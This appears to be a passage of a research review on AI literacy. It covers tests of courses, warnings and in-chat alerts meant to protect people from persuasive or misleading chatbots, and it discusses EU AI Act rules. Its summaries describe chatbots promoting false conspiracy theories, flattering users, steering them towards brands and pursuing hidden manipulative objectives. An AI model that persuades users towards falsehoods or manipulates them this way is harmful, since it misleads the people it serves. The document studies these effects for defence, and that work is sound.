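Chatbots can also talk people into such theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects (up 11.9 points and down 12.9). An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

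People did not recognise that the misleading chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one.

A warning that halved the effect of every chatbot would therefore have reduced the increase in false belief by about 7 points in one group and the correction by about 6 points in the other. Lowering people's trust in AI might well have this effect. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of extra trust. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that a course that reduced trust would weaken both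 kinds of persuasion, but it is a reason to test whether it would.

The chatbots changed what people would say in public less evenly than what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After talking to a chatbot that argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. The chatbots that argued for it raised this share by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when sharing something false could damage their reputation. A test that measures only posts or shares could therefore miss much false belief.

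### Testing people with good and bad advice

Discernment means accepting good arguments and advice while rejecting bad ones. Suppose a college wants to compare two courses. It gives 100 good and 100 bad pieces of financial advice to students who took course A, course B or neither.

| Group | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Right decisions | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
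| No course | 80 | 60 | 60% | 0.59 |
| Course A | 80 | 30 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Course B | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.52 |

Both courses halved the amount of bad advice that students accepted, so the two courses would look equally effective in a test that included only bad advice. But students who took course B also rejected 30 more pieces of good advice than untaught students, and they made no more correct decisions overall.

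The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. The discrimination index is

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted),

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the untaught students, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25, which gives 0.59. A score of 0 means that people cannot tell good advice from bad. A second index, c, measures the leaning. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, so a positive score here means a tendency to reject. It rises from −0.55 without a course to 0.26 after course B, whose students became more suspicious without becoming better judges.

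Course B looks even worse if most of the advice people get is good. If 90 of every 100 pieces of advice are good, untaught students will make 76 right decisions, students who took course A will make 79, and students who took course B will make 52. People can miss right answers by ignoring good advice even when nobody has warned them about AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses conversations in which students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. Students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 cases, and followed an incorrect suggestion in only 13. These counts don't show that students were too suspicious, because the chatbot may have given many more correct suggestions than incorrect ones.

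### A four-minute text and a two-hour workshop

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran a test of this kind with 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, which took 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

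The text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong answers, but it raised the share of right answers they ignored from 19.1 to 36.8 per cent.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test of a two-hour workshop with 116 students aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop covered how language models work and fail, and students also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a useful answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these left out information the chatbot needed.

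| Group | Accepted when good | Accepted when bad | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers, general introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| ChatGPT's answers, after the literacy text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| Suggested prompts, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| Suggested prompts, after the workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

The gap between good and bad appeared to narrow after the text and widen after the workshop, but neither change is certain. The Estonian data are compatible with the text cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raising it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that students had become averse to ChatGPT in general, because that should have made them reject more wrong answers too. But with so few students, a fall of about 12 points in their willingness to use ChatGPT's answers, whether right or wrong,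 would fit both results.

The design also counted some sensible behaviour as a mistake. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer had to choose from a list of four others. When ChatGPT was right, a student who declined its answer so that she could work out the puzzle herself would find the right answer missing from the list. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also ignored more right ones, as one would expect if some of them were trying to check. In ordinary life, they could have worked out the answer and then agreed with ChatGPT.

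In the French study, the difference in d′ (0.53 after the workshop, 0.28 without it) could be due to chance. The school also assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The students' next steps are better evidence. When workshop students used a poor suggested prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the other students. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on the quality of the prompt, and their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

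Suspicion also did less harm to these students' answers. Without the workshop, students' answers scored 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it. Workshop students' scores showed no such drop, perhaps because they knew what a replacement had to contain. A course that teaches people to doubt a chatbot should therefore also teach them how to get a better answer. Length alone may not explain why the text did worse, since Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment, by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

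Neither study used a chatbot that was set up to persuade people. ChatGPT's wrong answers were unintentional. A student can find an error in a maths puzzle by doing the maths, but a one-sided case for a policy may contain no errors to find.

### Explainer videos and doubt about the news

Some literacy campaigns show people what AI can fake and leave them to draw their own conclusions. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video on using the same tools to create a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A third group saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each a headline with an image, and said whether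 the event had happened. Four items were genuine and four were AI-generated fakes.

The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16 per cent compared with no video. If people would otherwise have called half the items fake, that would raise the figure to about 54 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the video raised doubt about the fakes more than about the genuine news. The odds were 11 per cent higher after the video about art, but that difference could be due to chance. In comments on the disinformation video, most people said it had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

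The disinformation video did not make people better at telling fakes from genuine items. Average d′, which measures this ability, was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video, and the data rule out an improvement of much more than 0.2. (The paper gives 0.52 for the art video, but the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.38, so this must be a misprint for about 0.2.) Across all three groups, d′ was 0.15, which is barely better than guessing. Someone would get that score by calling 53 per cent of the fakes and 47 per cent of the genuine items fake.

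The evidence that the video made people generally more suspicious is weaker than the abstract suggests. The group that saw it leaned further towards "fake" on the bias index, but the three groups did not differ significantly. The researchers found the effect only when they analysed all the individual answers together. Each person judged just eight items, so individual scores are very imprecise, and a small shift is easy to miss.

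Unsurprisingly, the video did not improve people's judgement, since it told them to expect fakes but gave no advice on spotting or checking one. In another experiment, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that the researchers made steadily less reliable. General calls for scepticism also failed to improve people's performance, and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, a German research centre.

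### Accuracy with a chatbot's help and without it

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people over four weeks to test whether a chatbot could help them tell real news from fake and teach them to do it alone. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four news items as real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

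Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average when people had the chatbot's help. But their accuracy on new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in the last week than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake news, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling fake news from real. If they had only become more inclined to believe things, their accuracy on real news should have risen.

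This is weak evidence that using AI damages people's judgement. The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness might explain the decline, especially because these items came at the end of sessions lasting about 40 minutes. At the start of each session, when people were fresh, the decline over four weeks was only 6.8 points and could be due to chance.

The evidence that people failed to learn is stronger. On those first items, the data rule out an improvement of more than about 2 points after four weeks. Many participants thought they had improved. Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical of the AI but more confident in it over time, including one who wrote at the end that it had taught them to cross-check sources. Feeling better informed about AI may not help people notice that they haven't improved. Neuroscience News reports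 in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. A course should therefore test learners with and without a chatbot.

The chatbot's conversational style may also matter. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of many conversational strategies, so it is only an idea for tutor designers to test. The study also provides little evidence about resisting bad advice. The researchers removed the items the chatbot got wrong before the study began, so participants who simply followed its advice would nearly always have been right.

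### What the persuasion experiments can show

Most experiments on protection against persuasive chatbots contain only part of a discernment test.

| Experiment | What the chatbot argued for | Protection tested |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Right answers for some questions, wrong ones for others | None |
| Costello and colleagues (2026) | Mostly false theories for some people, the case against them for others | An instruction to the chatbot to use only true claims |
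| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The view of most economists | Warnings of bias |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The user's side in a dispute | Banners about flattery |
| Orchinik and Rand | Political positions | General and specific warnings |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policies | AI label and intent disclosure |
| Fan and colleagues | A charity, a request for money, featured hotels | Tutorial on how models work |

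None of these studies gave people a warning or a lesson and then tested it against both accurate and misleading arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning helped people hold on to mistaken beliefs. But they had no group that talked to a misleading chatbot, so they cannot show whether the same warning would have prevented more harm than it caused. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their banners against flattery but not against justified support. Even if the banners had reduced the influence of flattery, people might also have started to ignore a chatbot that rightly took their side.

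Orchinik and Rand's warning and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure both reduced persuasion. On political questions, however, a smaller shift in opinion can reflect either better judgement or stubbornness, and the unchanged trust in AI after the warning does not show which it was. Fan and colleagues' charity and hotel tests cannot show whether the tutorial improved judgement either, because neither test had a right answer.

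The protection with the best evidence of passing a discernment test applies to the chatbot rather than the user. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the previous experiment. When it argued against one, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the chatbot stopped promoting the theory, and in some of these it ended up arguing against it.

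An operator who wants to mislead people will not add that instruction, so developers would have to build the restraint into their models. The fourth experiment shows that this is possible but not standard. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

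To test a lesson in the same way, researchers could randomly assign people to take it or not, and then to talk to a chatbot that argues for either a true or a false claim. The lesson improves judgement if it reduces the chatbot's influence much more when the claim is false than when it is true. Estimating that difference as precisely as the lesson's effect on false claims alone takes about four times as many people, which may be one reason such experiments are rare.

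For policies with no right answer, the chatbot could argue the same side with sound evidence for some people and invented evidence for others. Someone who knows the subject would have to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the case made in the sound version, because checking each fact separately would not be enough to make it fair. Even in the quarter of misleading conversations where its claims were most accurate, standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.5 points by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

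A teacher can run a simpler check in which an assistant tries to talk learners into sharing a made-up phone number and also into something sensible, such as adding a second login step to a practice account. The teacher then counts how many learners refuse the first request and how many accept the second. If at least one number rises and neither falls, the course is probably working. If refusals of both requests rise, it may only be teaching learners to say no.

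## Running a literacy programme and testing whether its effect lasts

People can do well in a test at the end of a course and forget what they learned before they need it. Almost all the evidence on protecting people from persuasive chatbots comes from studies that lasted a single day. Orchinik and Rand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Fan and colleagues each gave participants the warning or lesson, the conversation and the final questions in one sitting. The longest experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, exposed people to AI persuasion repeatedly but tested no lesson or warning. Nobody appears to have taught people about AI persuasion, waited a month and then had a chatbot try to persuade them. The nearest evidence comes from misinformation research, where psychologists have followed people for weeks or months.

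### What to teach

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that learners should experience how chatbots mislead people rather than just hear it described. In the paper's course, learners decide whether to accept each AI answer, check it or take it to a human expert, and the tasks become gradually riskier. Inoculation theory supports this approach, because in older experiments people who practised refuting an attack on their view resisted later persuasion better than people who had only read material supporting it. But those experiments tested how to protect views that people already held, whereas an AI course has to teach a skill that works on any subject. Komissarov acknowledges that the idea is untested for AI and has only informal classroom observations to support it.

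Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, used a chatbot for the practice. It played an opponent who put forward misconceptions, for example about binge drinking, and led the learner to refute them. Each of the 61 people in the analysis prepared for four topics in different ways: a lesson with the chatbot, reading an essay, writing their own refutations, and no preparation. They then read a convincing but false article on each topic. On a 15-point scale, their certainty about the truth fell by 0.5 points after the chatbot lesson, 1.6 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.2 with no preparation.

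The chatbot's advantage over no preparation was statistically significant in a direct comparison that left out extreme scores. In a model that accounted for differences between people and topics, the advantage shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3 and could easily be due to chance. Participants read the false article straight after the lesson, so this result doesn't show whether the protection lasts. Chatbot-led inoculation is promising, but nobody has yet shown that it works better than a good handout.

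Whatever its format, a programme should have learners practise on the kind of persuasion they will face. Political chatbots mostly argue politely from facts, so learners could read a chatbot's case for the city's driving charge, write down what an opponent would say, and then see which true facts the chatbot left out.

### In the chat window or beforehand

Two experiments from 2026 tested giving people help during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Half of the conditions used an ordinary chat, and the other half added an interface that highlighted manipulative wording in the chatbot's replies, named the tactics and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. People with the interface shifted 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective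 than people without it.

This is a larger reduction than any warning has achieved, but the conditions were favourable. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment does not show how the interface would affect trust in an honest one. The researchers also chose the hidden objective themselves, while a tool in everyday use would have to infer it from the chatbot's replies.

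Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried a prototype and found that participants read short tags directly beneath the chatbot's messages but rarely used a detailed side panel, which they found overwhelming. The final version interrupts the user once and makes further explanations optional.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared helping people during a conversation with briefing them beforehand. They randomly divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, pushed a brand or steered them in other ways. One group had no help, two learned about these tactics in advance, and two received alerts when a classifier detected a tactic. In each pair, one group only had to reflect and the other had to write a response.

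Only the simple alert significantly reduced how often people followed the steered recommendations, from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. When a written response was compulsory, the rate was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ reliably from either of those figures. Neither briefing significantly reduced the rate. The experiment had about 30 people per group and could easily have missed a modest benefit from the briefings, so its evidence that alerts help is stronger than its evidence that briefings do not.

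AI Watchdog runs in the browser, separately from the chatbot, so it does not depend on the chatbot operator's honesty. But its alerts may become less effective with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people stopped noticing repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings varied in appearance. People also ignored warnings more often when the warnings interrupted a task than when they came at a quieter moment. An alert could therefore wait until the user has finished reading a reply, as long as it appears before they act on the reply.

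A lesson and an alert could also work together. The lesson could explain what "this reply gives only one side" means and how to respond, and the alert could remind people of the lesson weeks later. None of these experiments compared the combination with each part alone.

### How long inoculation lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence on durability, from five experiments with 11,759 people. The experiments tested three lessons. The first was a text about a single false claim, that climate scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. The second was *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation in a harmless setting, and the third was a short video about manipulative emotional language. After about ten days, some people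 received a booster, which was either a second lesson or a reminder.

The table gives each lesson's benefit in standard deviations, relative to people who had no lesson. The outcomes differed, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on one climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
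| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its benefit in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Maertens and colleagues compare this to an ordinary forgetting curve. How much people remembered of the lesson was consistently the best predictor of whether they resisted. They suggest that the text's effect lasted because it dealt with one specific claim, which is easier to remember and recognise than a set of techniques. This approach is poorly suited to AI literacy, because a lesson on one claim covers very little of what a chatbot might argue.

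The video experiment compared three boosters. Repeating the video left a benefit of 0.25 standard deviations, and reminding people that misinformation is dangerous left a benefit of 0.26, both about the same as no booster. A video that explained again how to spot manipulative language left a benefit of 0.44. A booster should therefore explain the method again, since reminding people of the danger seems to add little. For the text lesson, the booster's advantage over a single lesson was not significant.

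According to the paper's discussion, the effect of video loses significance within two weeks without a booster, but the experiment in the table still found an effect after 29 days. Differences in testing may explain part of this discrepancy, since the same paper reports that answering questions about a lesson can itself help people remember it. A school that quizzes everyone right after a course may also see longer-lasting results than one that does not.

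### What a later follow-up measures

A follow-up can test whether people still resist a new attempt at persuasion, or whether they have kept the benefit of resisting an earlier one. Maertens and colleagues tested the first in the climate experiment by making some people wait 8 or 29 days before they saw the misinformation. Two trials of election prebunking tested the second.

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,293 American registered voters. Some read an AI-written article that refuted a false election rumour in advance, a method called prebunking, while the others read an unrelated article about office work. All of them then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the comparison group and fell slightly, from 4.85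 to 4.78, in the prebunking group. Prebunking thus mainly prevented the persuasive article from increasing belief. The difference of about half a point had shrunk a week later but was still significant. Prebunking also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.19 points at first, but this effect was no longer detectable after a week.

A larger trial around the 2024 election compared articles with chatbots. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,432 voters before election day and 4,385 of them again about one to three weeks later. Prebunking still reduced belief in the rumours at the second survey, but the gain in confidence in the election did not last as well. The researchers note that confidence depends heavily on whether people's side won, which could have hidden a remaining effect.

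The article reduced belief in rumours about as much as the chatbot did. Only a tenth of participants were assigned to the article, so the trial could have missed a small difference. Still, a programme with little money can reasonably start with text. In both trials, the researchers knew in advance which claims they were protecting people from. An election office can do the same for a rumour about dead voters, but it cannot predict every argument a chatbot will make in a private conversation.

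### Recognising a technique and resisting a persuader

Much of the evidence on prebunking at scale concerns whether people can name a manipulation technique. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 campaign that reached 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 with a 19-second video. The video warned them about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, they saw a poll in their feed on whether another headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones.

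In the video group, 59.6 per cent of the 403 people who answered chose correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent of 403 in the comparison group. Five months later, 66.4 per cent of 244 people in the video group and 44.0 per cent of 432 in the comparison group chose correctly, so the gap was still about 22 percentage points. Both polls drew on the same two groups, though the people who answered were probably different each time.

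That is a remarkable result for such a short video, but it may overstate the effect. Instagram does not allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months to set up the comparison group, which is a sensible substitute. The bigger problem is that they polled only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12 per cent of those it reached. These people may already have been more interested in the subject, and fewer than 1 per cent of them answered the first poll.

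If the video caused the whole 21-point gain and only people who watched at least half of it benefited, the average gain among everyone reached would be about 2.6 points. The campaign would still have been cheap. At the reported $8.25 per thousand showings of the advertisement, it cost about $7,300, or 16 cents for each of those viewers.

The poll was also a very easy test of a narrow skill. It had one question with two options, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent on average. Someone who remembered only that the video was about scary headlines could have picked the right answer. The poll included no honest headline, so it could not show whether viewers had become suspicious of everything. Van der Linden and colleagues describe identification as only a first step towards resistance.

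People can recognise an attempt to influence them and still be persuaded. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which many people noticed that an assistant was steering them but chose the promoted product anyway. They also cite five studies, with 7,286 people in total, in which inoculation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true from false unless the inoculation came with a reminder to think about accuracy. But a meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything, so recognition sometimes leads to better judgement.

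In their own experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The simple alerts changed what people did, but didn't detectably increase flagging or how aware of manipulation people said they were. People followed the chatbot most when it flattered them (77 per cent of the time) and flagged flattery least (4 per cent). They flagged replies most when the chatbot claimed human-like feelings or experiences (14 per cent), but still followed it 73 per cent of the time in those cases. Flagging takes effort, so people may have noticed a tactic without flagging it. Even so, these results are a good reason not to use flags as the measure of protection.

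People can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. A traveller may notice that a chatbot is pushing one hotel and still like the hotel. A voter may recognise a one-sided case without knowing what the other side would say. A programme should therefore measure what people believe or do after a real attempt to persuade them, and use a quiz on persuasion techniques only to check whether they remember the lesson.

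### How many people a test needs

To find out whether a course still works after a month, an organiser could randomly assign half of the volunteers to take it now and the other half to take it after the study. Four weeks after the first course, everyone would talk to a persuasive chatbot, and the organiser would compare how far each group's opinions shifted. If the chatbot made both good and bad arguments, the organiser could also see whether the course had helped people tell them apart.

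The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × variance / difference².

Here z₁ is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power). If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and so a variance of 25², or 625, detecting a 4-point reduction in persuasion requires 2 × 2.8² × 625 / 16, or about 610 people per group. A standard deviation of 25 is realistic, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures imply one of about 27.

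The next table applies the same formula to published experiments. Some of them measured choices instead of attitudes, so to compare their sizes, the last column shows the smallest effect each could have detected on a 100-point scale with that standard deviation.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand, housing | About 996 | 3.1 |
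| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 500 | 4.4 |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 topics | About 405 | 4.9 |
| Smith and colleagues | About 244 | 6.3 |
| Fan and colleagues | About 137 | 8.5 |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | About 30 | 18 |

Good measurement can make up for a smaller sample. In the housing experiment, Orchinik and Rand averaged five answers and adjusted for people's starting views. This reduced the effective standard deviation to about 12 points, which allowed them to detect an effect of only 1.8 points. Without that added precision, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 2,450 people per group, because the required sample quadruples each time the effect halves.

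Forgetting makes this problem worse. The climate text's benefit fell from 0.74 to 0.28 standard deviations in a month, so a test of what remained would need about seven times as many people as a test on the day. Some people will also drop out. In the 2026 election trial, 81 per cent of participants returned for the second survey, and at that rate a study would need to start with about 760 people per group to finish with 610. Organisers should also check who leaves. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 per cent of the unwarned group dropped out after being assigned, compared with 11.6 per cent of those who saw the specific warning. That difference could be due to chance, but if the people most annoyed by a warning leave, results from those who stay may make the warning look better or worse than it is.

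A single school cannot run a test of this size. With 60 pupils in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points, as large as the whole effect of a strong chatbot. Several schools could pool their results, but they would probably have to assign whole classes, and classmates tend to resemble each other. If 5 per cent of the variation in answers comes from differences between classes of 25, the number of pupils needed in each group rises from about 610 to 1,350. A national education ministry or a large employer could run a trial that large. A school that cannot run one should use a course that has passed a larger trial, and use its own results only to check for serious problems.

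Even large trials are too small to show whether a literacy lesson protects people from covert persuasion. In the eight-week field experiment, covert persuasion shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting that a lesson had halved this effect would take about 54,000 people per group, though adjusting for their starting views could reduce that number. Programmes should test their lessons against open, sustained conversations, where the persuasive effect is large enough for a trial to detect a reduction.

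### What the law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, softened this requirement. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. They should take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the AI. Under the amended article, organisations do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

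According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law was changed because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. That is a fair objection to a uniform standard, but the law lets employers comply without checking whether their training works. Article 4 also covers only people who work with AI for the organisation, so a bank has to support the AI literacy of the staff who run its chatbot but not that of customers whom the chatbot persuades to take out a loan.

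For schools, the preamble mentions DigComp, a European framework for citizens' general digital skills, and another European framework on AI literacy for primary and secondary pupils. The Commission and national governments "could take into account" both when they support organisations' training. This wording does not oblige any school to teach either, and neither the preamble nor Article 4 requires anyone to test whether pupils or staff can resist persuasion.

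The amended law leaves room for such a test. It instructs the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and it instructs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and national governments, to recommend common objectives. Those objectives could include resisting a misleading chatbot while still accepting good advice, and the examples could show employers how to check whether trainees can do both a month after the training.
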